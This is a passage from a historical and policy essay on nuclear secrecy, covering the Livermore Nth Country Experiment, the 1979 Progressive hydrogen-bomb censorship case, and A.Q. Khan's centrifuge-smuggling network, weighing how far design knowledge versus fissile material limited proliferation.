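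Nobody could rule that out, because the group had not worked in isolation. They had also found an idea rather than a complete design. The authors eventually agreed to remove the passage, and their book received almost no notice when it came out in 1948.

### How the Livermore experiment worked

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, set up a more careful test. American analysts had begun to talk about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of countries might build the bomb after the first four. China had not yet tested its first device, but President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

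According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory asked whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" and limited to unclassified technology, could produce a credible weapon design. The explosion had to be "militarily significant". The laboratory gave no figure for this, but suggested that a few of the weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

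David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964, working half time. Robert Selden joined full time in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the Livermore laboratory. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, in areas of physics far from weapons. Selden had studied liquid helium. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes them as typical of the physicists the laboratory hired, with little knowledge even of reactors.

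The participants could use any unclassified publication they could find. US law treated whatever they worked out from these sources as Restricted Data, so they needed security clearances and had to work inside the laboratory's fence. Because this put them close to people who knew the answers, the laboratory kept them apart from other staff and allowed them to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the reports, said that this was to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", the danger Parsons had pointed to in 1947.

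They could also ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments, as long as these used published techniques. The staff reported the results and volunteered nothing else. Frank compared them to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston, but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

Dobson and Selden had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. By then the group had put in about three person-years of work, almost half of it on the final report and other documents. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test of their device, and the committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

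### Whether the design would have worked

The official conclusion was that a country with limited resources could develop a credible weapon from open sources. Dobson and Selden believed that their design was credible without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

Two other Livermore scientists, F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, reviewed the work and were more doubtful. They used the laboratory's computer programs, which the participants could not use, and got results that disagreed with some of the participants' numbers. They called confidence in the predicted size of the explosion "unwarranted", but the Energy Department has withheld most of the rest of their critique, so readers cannot tell how large the disagreement was.

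Decades later, Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, presents the experiment as proof that such physicists could design "a working atom bomb". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objects that this goes beyond the evidence. He found nothing in the 1967 summary report suggesting that anyone but the participants expected the design to work as planned. He adds that American and Soviet designers gained confidence in their calculations from a long history of test explosions, which newcomers would lack. He guesses, on what he calls a hunch, that the design would have produced a few kilotons at most, well below Hiroshima, if it had worked at all.

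Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and releases US government records, weaken part of Wellerstein's case. In his briefing to officials, Frank said that the experiment had succeeded and that this fact was unclassified, though he may have meant only that the participants had met their goal of producing a credible design. A State Department notice for one of the briefings called the design "workable", but the official who wrote it had learned about the experiment from an earlier briefing, so the notice is not independent confirmation. Frank was also the source of the remark about Hiroshima.

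Frank and the reviewers could both have been right, since a bomb can explode with much less force than its designers predict. The evidence suggests that the design would probably have produced some nuclear explosion, but its size is quite uncertain. The laboratory never defined "militarily significant", so even knowing the yield might not settle whether the participants had met that requirement.

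### What the experiment left out

The laboratory deliberately tested only one part of making a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's five tasks, described earlier, make the omissions easier to see:

| Task | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Designing the weapon | Two or three physicists produced a design on paper |
| Obtaining the fissile material | The laboratory set this problem aside |
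| Obtaining the other parts | The laboratory ruled out problems of engineering and fabrication |
| Checking that everything works | Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments on request and supplied results for a hypothetical test |
| Assembling a weapon that a military can deliver | Nobody attempted it |

The design task was easier in some ways than it would have been for a real country, since few small countries in the 1960s had Livermore's computers or experimental staff. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the work, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The participants also reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. The Energy Department has withheld the details, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly the experiment excluded secret information.

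Other conditions made the task harder. A real programme could hire engineers and more experienced physicists, and its staff could talk to each other freely. Frank and his colleagues recognised that their own silence might hold the participants back. The participants also chose a harder type of bomb than they needed, partly because they found it more interesting. Eby and Germain remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

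Nobody can say which set of conditions mattered more, because the laboratory ran the experiment only once. One team's result can show that a task is possible, but not how often other teams would fail.

### What independent derivation means for secrecy

Even with these limits, the experiment supports premise 1, that design information escaped control. People at Livermore with no access to secret designs produced at least a plausible one from published science, which catching every spy would not have prevented. The US government could classify their work because it was done in an American laboratory, but it could not stop physicists elsewhere from reading the same publications.

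Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers at Los Alamos did not, and they had two decades of further publications to read. Knowing that a bomb was possible comes close to what the scientists of 1945 meant by the only secret. Because the literature kept growing, the date affects whether a group could design a bomb from published science, and a group that failed with the literature of 1946 might have succeeded with that of 1964.

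In the calculation used for the Soviet bomb, the experiment gives a rough value for D, the design time, of about three years for a small team working partly part-time. It gives no value for M, the time for fissile material, so it cannot show that material was the slower track. However, a cost estimate in the 1967 report suggests that producing the material would have cost far more than employing three physicists. The estimate describes plutonium production as "the major expense" and puts the necessary plants at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

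A paper design also has to be built. Frank doubted that even stolen blueprints would convey much of the understanding a programme needed, which is relevant to tacit knowledge. According to the National Security Archive, the final report contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. But no shop tried, and Wellerstein points out that the builders would also have had to avoid fatal accidents.

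The Energy Department still treats the results as sensitive and has withheld even the list of public sources the participants used. Although anyone could find these books and articles in a library, a list of the useful ones would save a newcomer much of the search. The National Security Archive, which is challenging some of the deletions, agrees that design information deserves special protection but regards access to fissile material as the larger barrier.

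At the briefings, Dobson and Selden were asked what they would now tell their spies to steal. The department has also withheld their answer, which might show what they could not find in published work.

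## Forbidding publication: the Progressive case of 1979

The US government could keep the results of the Nth Country Experiment secret because the physicists worked in its laboratory and held security clearances. In 1979 it tried to impose the same secrecy on Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had no clearance. Morland had written an article about how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with a circulation of around 40,000. A federal court blocked the article for six months. The government then dropped its lawsuit, and the magazine printed the article in November.

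### Restricted Data and ordinary secrets

Most official secrets in the United States are classified under rules that presidents set by executive order. Quist explains that information becomes classified under these rules only when an official determines that it qualifies. The rules mainly cover what the government produces. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes President Carter's 1978 order, which barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no secret information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it.

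Restricted Data needs no such decision. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but the two proved hard to separate. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in North America. The final Act covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power.

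Under the born-secret doctrine, information falls into this category as soon as it exists, and officials can only take it out. The doctrine also covers private work. Quist notes an odd result, which is that a private citizen could discover something and then have no right to possess it, for lack of a clearance. The Act forbids passing the discovery on to unauthorised people, but not making it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed the controls, because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Officials could now release information if publication carried no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 Act had required that publication not adversely affect the country's defence and security. But Congress kept the born-secret rule and added weapon design by name to the definition of Restricted Data. The 1954 Act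 made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also let the government seek a court order to prevent a violation.

Officials rarely used these powers against outsiders. According to *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015), the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, adopted a policy of "no comment" on outsiders' speculation. The commission might appeal privately to an editor's patriotism, but it generally avoided threatening prosecution, because telling an outsider that he had found a secret would give the secret away.

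The Commission treated insiders more strictly. In 1950 *Scientific American* printed an article on the hydrogen bomb by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to the weapons programme. When Hans Bethe repeated some of the same basic points in the next article, the Commission had them removed, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Bethe knew the secret research, so his choice of words could have revealed something about it that Ridenour's could not.

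### Morland's article

Morland opposed nuclear weapons and thought that secrecy made citizens leave decisions about them to experts. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* says that Morland got the idea for his project from a 1976 book by Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore laboratory. York criticised the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb but said that he was leaving out one central technical fact, which was still secret, and Morland decided to find out what it was.

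Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, interviewed people who worked on weapons, and read what was publicly available. His reading included an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*). The government alleged that he had probably received classified information as well. This was hard to rule out because people who know a secret can confirm a guess without meaning to, as William Parsons had pointed out about the Pennsylvania physicists in the 1940s.

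On 27 February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials decided a significant part of it was Restricted Data. They met the editors on 2 March and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the magazine could print the rest. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily uncover such an important secret. The magazine refused the offer, and the government sued on 8 March.

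### The injunction and Judge Warren's reasoning

The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

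The local judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, and Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, took over. On 9 March, Warren issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the article while both sides prepared sworn statements for a fuller hearing.

The secretaries of state and defence told Warren that publication would help spread hydrogen bombs. Bethe testified for the government that the article's ideas were not in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the government's Argonne laboratory, said on the magazine's behalf that any competent physicist could work out the ideas from Teller's encyclopedia article. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at Livermore, also disputed the government's claims. His support mattered because the magazine's other experts had no direct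 knowledge of weapon design.

Warren decided between these experts from their written statements, without a hearing at which lawyers could cross-examine them. He declined to appoint a neutral panel because he thought it would only add more opinions. Morland and the editors could not read the secret statements because they had refused clearances that would have bound them to silence. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell their clients what they had read.

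In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not decide the case. Those papers were historical, the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and no law like the Atomic Energy Act applied to them. He then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no one could reverse.

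Warren called this difference the "disparity of risk", and it is the weakest part of his reasoning. He compared how bad the two outcomes would be without estimating how likely the worse one was. If one outcome is annihilation, even a tiny chance of it outweighs almost any harm to a magazine, and a judge could use the same argument to suppress a physics textbook. Warren himself wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that building a hydrogen bomb required a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. Those facts made the worse outcome less likely, but he left them out of his comparison.

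Judge Warren did not want to issue the order. On the morning of 26 March he proposed that two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge mediate, and gave both sides until two o'clock to decide. The attempt failed, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Warren then granted a preliminary injunction, which would keep the article out of print until a full trial.

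### Whether assembling public facts creates a secret

The government admitted that some of Morland's facts were already public, but argued that the danger came from putting them together. A reader has to know which of many published ideas are relevant and which of the plausible ones are wrong, and Morland had done this work for the magazine's readers.

Warren supported this argument with an example from the late 1930s. French physicists working on the chain reaction overlooked that neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions, which then caused more. This seems obvious now, but no nuclear physicist noticed their mistake for about a year. An article that helped a country avoid such mistakes could save it time, and Warren thought it was worth delaying other countries even if they would eventually get the hydrogen bomb. General Groves also defended secrecy as a way to delay other countries.

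The experience of George Rathjens, who taught political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is some further evidence for the government's position. For years he had challenged his students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. When he saw a draft of Morland's article, he urged the magazine not to print it and sent the draft to the Energy Department.

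The magazine answered that a foreign government could find whatever Morland had found. Its lawyers relied on *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 case about a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, catalogues, conversations and other public sources, and the appeals court held that the espionage law did not cover such information. The lawyers also argued that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague, because a citizen could not tell which information was Restricted Data and which the government had released.

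Both sides had a point about Morland's contribution. Rathjens's students suggest that the work was not trivial, so the article could have saved its readers some effort. But Wellerstein argues that a state with a weapons programme could assign a team of physicists with far better training than Morland's to the same problem. This is a persuasive argument that such a state needed little help, but it does not show that every state would have found the answer as soon without the article.

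### Secret reports on open shelves

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found two Livermore weapons reports in the public section of the library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified them by mistake, and the magazine said they had been available for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed what the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine also cited recent articles, including some in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* that discussed the secret because of the lawsuit.

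In a second ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) refused the request on 15 June. He dismissed the press articles as speculative and much less complete than Morland's. He held that releasing the library reports by mistake had not put them in "the public domain", and noted that staff had removed them once they discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

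Warren dealt with the library reports by relying on an earlier ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. The judges in that case had reasoned that readers doubt rumours but trust an official who would know. By that reasoning, the library reports, written by government weapons scientists, should have counted for more than any magazine article. Warren's ruling may be good law, because otherwise one clerk's mistake could permanently declassify a secret. But the injunction was supposed to keep the information from other countries, and he had no evidence that it still could.

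### Charles Hansen's letter and the government's withdrawal

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. On 27 August 1979 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had worked out about the hydrogen bomb from public sources and accusing several government scientists of leaking secrets. He sent copies to newspapers.

The Energy Department declared the letter classified and obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in *The Progressive*'s home city, printed the letter on 16 September. Wellerstein says a student newspaper printed it, but this looks like a slip. According to the Energy Department's account in a House Committee on Government Operations report, publication by a third party made both of its lawsuits pointless.

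The government then asked the courts to dismiss both cases as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Quist accepts this explanation and writes that the newspaper had printed essentially the same information as Morland's article. Wellerstein thinks the government was trying to end the cases before it lost on appeal.

The government's arguments in June make Wellerstein's reading more likely. It had told Warren that other publications did not matter unless they were as accurate and detailed as Morland's. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good. By the government's earlier standard, his letter should not have ended the case. Officials may still have believed that too much had come out for the injunction to be useful, and the two motives are compatible.

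### How the lawsuit disclosed information

Before the lawsuit, a foreign weapon designer could read several published guesses about how the hydrogen bomb worked, but could not tell which was right. By suing to stop Morland's article, the government pointed to his. If it had declined to comment, the article would have been another guess by a writer with little scientific training.

Government witnesses then revealed more. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence and a nuclear weapons expert, swore in an affidavit that the article correctly described, in general terms, the basic principles of the weapon. In April, scientists at Argonne complained to Senator John Glenn that the government had in effect confirmed that Morland's account was correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. The Energy Department classified their letter too. The House Committee on Government Operations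 later raised the question of whether the government had wrongly disclosed secrets in Brown's affidavit and one other, but did not answer it.

Warren also confirmed the article's accuracy in his findings. He wrote that no correct description of the type of design used in American weapons existed in the public domain, and that Morland's description was more accurate and detailed than any before it. He could hardly have explained the injunction otherwise, because an inaccurate article would have posed little danger.

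The lawsuit helped Morland improve his account. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says his article contained some errors. A month after it appeared, he published corrections using information gathered during the case, including one of the Livermore reports and Hansen's letter. Officials had partly authenticated the corrected version.

A policy of "no comment" would also have had problems. If officials broke their silence only to object to accurate articles, each objection would confirm a secret. The policy worked only if they stayed silent about true and false guesses alike, which meant letting outsiders publish some real secrets.

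### Whether any state gained

No state is known to have used Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein writes that no new country developed one during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, and North Korea has since made the same claim. A country that had used the article would have no reason to say so, and its scientists could also have used Hansen's letter or the reports from the Los Alamos library. It is therefore impossible to rule out that the article helped a country slightly, but the record does not support Warren's fear of annihilation.

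A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, which makes its design of little immediate use to most countries. The earlier calculation for the Soviet bomb can be adapted to show why. Suppose that a country needs F years to get a working atomic bomb and H years to find a workable hydrogen bomb design, and works on both at once. It then needs another B years to build the weapon. The total is

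max(F, H) + B years.

A published design shortens the time a country needs to design a hydrogen bomb, but the country also needs an atomic bomb and the fissile material inside it. Suppose getting the atomic bomb takes ten years, designing the hydrogen bomb takes six, and the country works on both at once. Cutting the design time to one year saves nothing, because the country still has to wait for its atomic bomb. If it already has atomic bombs, the same cut saves five years. These numbers are invented, and real designers might need experience with atomic bombs before they could make much progress on the hydrogen bomb.

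Warren observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, and took this as evidence that the information was hard to get. But the main reason so few had it was that few countries had atomic bombs at all. Besides those five, only India had tested a nuclear device by 1979, though Israel probably had some atomic bombs.

The government's argument was stronger, though, for countries that already had atomic bombs. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but still had no hydrogen bomb in 1967, when China tested one and President de Gaulle complained that France was being left behind. A correct design in 1960 might have saved France several years, depending on how much of the delay came from missing ideas and how much from materials or priorities. By 1979 hardly any country had atomic bombs but no hydrogen bomb. India had tested a nuclear device and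 could read the article, but it claimed no hydrogen bomb test for another 19 years, so either it lacked something other than the idea or it was not in a hurry.

The benefits of publishing are also doubtful. Morland believed that his article contributed to antinuclear activism in the following years, but a former official of the US arms control agency, cited by Wellerstein, thought it had not increased public scrutiny of nuclear weapons or pressure for arms control. When Morland presented the secret to journalists, he found them politely uninterested.

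### The question that no appeals court answered

The magazine had appealed to a higher court in Chicago, which refused to speed up the case because the magazine's lawyers had given up their right to a quick appeal. Morland and the editors learned only from the court that their lawyers had done this. Once the government withdrew, the appeal judges had nothing left to decide.

Warren's ruling therefore settled very little, because it was a preliminary decision by a single district judge and did not bind other courts. He found that the Atomic Energy Act was not too vague or broad, but the House Committee on Government Operations noted that he never directly addressed the born-secret doctrine, though he arguably accepted it implicitly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the doctrine as a precedent for withholding research ideas, but the government dropped this case before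 the appeals court could rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

At a committee hearing in March 1980, an Energy Department official claimed that the Act had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey objected that it had not suppressed the information, and asked whether the threat of using the law was a better weapon than the law itself. A department lawyer agreed that this "may very well be true". In June the department still told the committee that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism", because the government had won orders against both the magazine and the student newspaper. In September the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

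Private companies have been easier to control than *The Progressive*. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four firms to stop their research on gas centrifuges, and Quist reports that all four complied. A company has more to lose from a dispute with the government than a magazine that wants to challenge government secrecy, so a threat may be enough to make a company comply.

Since 1998, Energy Department rules have required the secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats privately produced information as Restricted Data. This requirement fits awkwardly with the born-secret doctrine, under which officials have nothing to decide. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the power to classify private work "constitutionally questionable" and dates its most recent use to 2001. The 2001 decision covered a method of enriching uranium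 with lasers. Like the centrifuge research of the 1960s, this was production information, which can help a country without an atomic bomb make the material for one.

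## Information for making the material: the A.Q. Khan network

A.Q. Khan took information on how to enrich uranium out of the Netherlands in 1975 and used it to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, he and a network of middlemen sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and, by his own confession, North Korea. If premise 3 is right and fissile material was the main barrier to nuclear weapons, these sales should have been much more dangerous than Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

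### The theft from Urenco

Germany, the Netherlands and Britain set up the Urenco consortium to supply fuel for their nuclear power stations. It enriched uranium with gas centrifuges at several plants, including one at Almelo in the Netherlands. In May 1972, soon after finishing a doctorate in metallurgical engineering, Khan joined FDO, an engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan visited the Almelo plant within a week, without official clearance.

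*The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) reports that Almelo had strict security rules but its staff were relaxed about following them. FDO had obtained a limited clearance for Khan partly on the grounds that his wife was Dutch, though she was a Dutch-speaking South African with a British passport. In late 1974 Khan's employers asked him to translate documents on the most advanced German centrifuges, and he had 16 days alone with them. *Part 1* (2021), a guide to archive files on the affair, adds that he could take documents home and that witnesses saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

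Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted Khan at FDO. He seems to have spotted an opportunity after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help, and the government told him to stay where he was and learn more. By August 1975 Pakistan was buying centrifuge parts from Urenco's suppliers. The Dutch authorities, who had been watching Khan for some time, made FDO move him to other work in October. He left for Pakistan in December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

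Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister and later prime minister, said the Netherlands could have stopped Khan. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he recalls that American intelligence wanted to let Khan go and follow him. Laufer also reports two American requests not to arrest Khan, but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was already working in Pakistan.

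In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had never received a proper summons. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, a Dutch government working group could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on. Khan said that everything he had used was already in print. That claim is hard to believe, because Pakistan's first working centrifuge was adapted from a German design he had worked with in the Netherlands.

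### What Pakistan still had to buy

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory. It first enriched uranium in April 1978 at Kahuta, near Islamabad, little more than two years after Khan had left the Netherlands. But Breivik and Toft report that the plant was not fully operational until 1984. Political leaders wanted quick results, so the staff took shortcuts, and centrifuges broke down and had to be replaced. Pakistan did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft.

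Pakistan had the drawings but lacked the industry to make everything in them, so it had to import many of the parts. Laufer considers Khan's knowledge of the suppliers more important than his knowledge of the technology. The Dutch government asked two companies not to deliver 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes, but it had no specific ban it could enforce, and the companies delivered them.

These purchases made the programme visible. An order for specialised electrical equipment led to an investigation in Britain, and from 1978 newspapers named Khan in reports about secret buying. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"* shows American officials discussing the "brutal" possibility of another country destroying the Pakistani plants. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded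 Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as an ally. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981, three years before Kahuta was working properly.

The United States therefore had years to act against the plant. It decided that other aims mattered more, so we learn little from this case about whether it could have stopped Pakistan.

### China's reported gift of uranium

By Khan's account, a Pakistani military aircraft left Ürümqi, China, in 1982 with a bomb blueprint and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) summarises a Washington Post report on the written accounts in which he described the flight. American officials told the Post that they had known about the transfer for decades, and that China had denied it when they raised it privately.

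Khan was under house arrest when the report appeared and had an interest in showing that governments had approved this kind of trade. The weapon documents that Libya surrendered in 2003 came originally from China, which is separate evidence for the blueprint. The claim about the uranium rests mainly on Khan's word and on the American officials who supported it. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) cites a 1983 State Department report, which concluded that China had helped Pakistan with fissile material production and "possibly nuclear device design".

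If Khan's account is accurate, China had its uranium under control and chose to give some of it away. Under Premise 3, governments could control fissile material, but this control helps prevent proliferation only if they want to withhold the material. The gift could also have let Pakistan build two bombs without waiting for Kahuta, though a larger arsenal would still have needed a plant.

Khan's laboratory made the enriched uranium, but the rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission developed the country's first nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, two weeks after a new round of Indian tests.

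### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services thought he was still buying only for his own country. Pakistan was also switching to a better centrifuge, which left him with a surplus of older machines and parts.

Khan made little secret of what he could offer. From 1987 his laboratory published technical papers with details that Western governments kept classified. In one, he said he wanted "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, suggest that the papers may also have been advertisements. They think he acted out of pan-Islamic feeling and hostility to Western controls as well as for money. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, a journalist collected a brochure of "nuclear-related products"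 from the laboratory's stand, though Pakistani intelligence said the brochure was a fake.

Iran became Khan's first major customer in 1987. By 1995 the network had supplied centrifuge drawings and, by Laufer's count, more than 2,000 components and partly assembled units. Albright and Hinderstein report that the shipments included 500 older centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's own programme. The 500 together could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, so Iran would have needed many more. According to Reuters' *Libya*, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large underground enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without Khan's help.

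Much less is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. He visited at least 13 times, and his laboratory bought missile technology there. Many analysts suspect that Pakistan paid with enrichment technology, but President Pervez Musharraf said it had paid in cash, and North Korea has denied receiving the technology. In the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*, Sharon Squassoni writes that the lack of inspections has left the United States guessing about North Korea's ability to enrich uranium.

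In 1990, Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors they had received nothing.

Libya placed the largest order, for a complete plant that could make enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. By then Khan was acting as a broker, and many of the goods never passed through Pakistan. Workshops in several countries made different parts and sent them to Dubai, where the network repacked them for Libya. The owners of a Malaysian factory said they had thought they were working for the oil and gas industry.

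### The seizure of the BBC China

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003 authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya, and searched it in the Italian port of Taranto. They found parts that the Malaysian factory had made for about 1,000 centrifuges.

On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. It had been negotiating with the United States and Britain for several years, so the seizure probably added to the pressure rather than causing the decision by itself. The search missed another container of parts from the same ship. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyan government reported it.

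Libya's disclosures, and earlier ones by Iran, gave investigators much of what they knew about Khan's sales. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said that no government official had authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. Khan later said he had been forced to confess. Pakistan never let the IAEA interview him in person, which is one reason the accounts of his sales still have gaps.

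Many experts doubt that Khan acted alone, because his laboratory was under military security and could move goods by cargo plane without customs checks. If senior officers approved the sales, part of the trade was state policy, as China's gift had been.

### What each country received

The table combines the accounts by Laufer, by Albright and Hinderstein, and by the IAEA. Its last row describes the situation around the end of 2003.

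| | Pakistan | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Yes, from China | Yes, with parts missing | None confirmed; Iran denies it | None confirmed; North Korea denies it |
| Centrifuge drawings | Yes, from the Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Components | Many, mostly from European firms | 20 assembled older machines, parts for 200 more, two newer machines and many parts for others | Several hundred older machines and many parts | Probably a few sample or discarded machines |
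| Material | Reportedly weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, from China | About two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | None reported | Possibly some depleted uranium hexafluoride |
| Advice | Chinese weapons experts and technicians | Technical help from the network | Possibly training in Pakistan | Lists of suppliers |
| Achieved by the end of 2003 | Tested weapons and its own supply of highly enriched uranium | No enriched uranium and no work on a weapon | Centrifuge enrichment and a large plant under construction; no known weapon | Uncertain progress in enrichment; no nuclear test until 2006 |

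North Korea's later tests are little help in judging Khan's contribution, because the country had also made plutonium, which needs no centrifuges. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted metal tubing that was bound for North Korea and seemed intended for centrifuges, so the country was probably still building up its enrichment programme.

Pakistan and Libya both had centrifuge drawings, foreign parts and a Chinese weapon design, but Pakistan was better able to use them. It had trained many nuclear scientists abroad since the 1950s, and Khan had worked with people who built centrifuges.

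### Why Libya had a design and parts but no bomb

Khan first offered Libya enrichment technology in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya's past programme. He explained to a senior Libyan official what the technology would require, and the official decided that Libya had neither the people nor the industry for it. A foreign expert was already helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but when he left in 1992, after about ten years, they still did not have one that worked.

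Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and agreed to buy the older type of centrifuge. In January 1991 it received drawings and some components, but no complete machines. Libyan officials felt the information was not worth what they had paid. After the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

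Contact resumed in 1995, and two years later Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and the parts for 200 more. Libya did not run a successful test of a single centrifuge until October 2000. The Libyans then began to connect centrifuges into three groups, but they had not completed any of the groups when they moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002.

By that time Libya had also ordered 10,000 of the newer centrifuges. Each has about 100 different components, so the network had to supply roughly a million parts. They began to arrive in large numbers in December 2002, but they did not include the rotating parts, which a centrifuge needs to enrich uranium. A South African company had tried and failed to make the most difficult of these. Libya had bought a workshop from the network, and Albright and Hinderstein think Libya might have had to make whatever the network could not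 supply.

Libya was also short of uranium in the right form. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger by 1981, but centrifuges need uranium as a gas, and Libya never acquired the means to make it. Libya discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas through the network and received about two.

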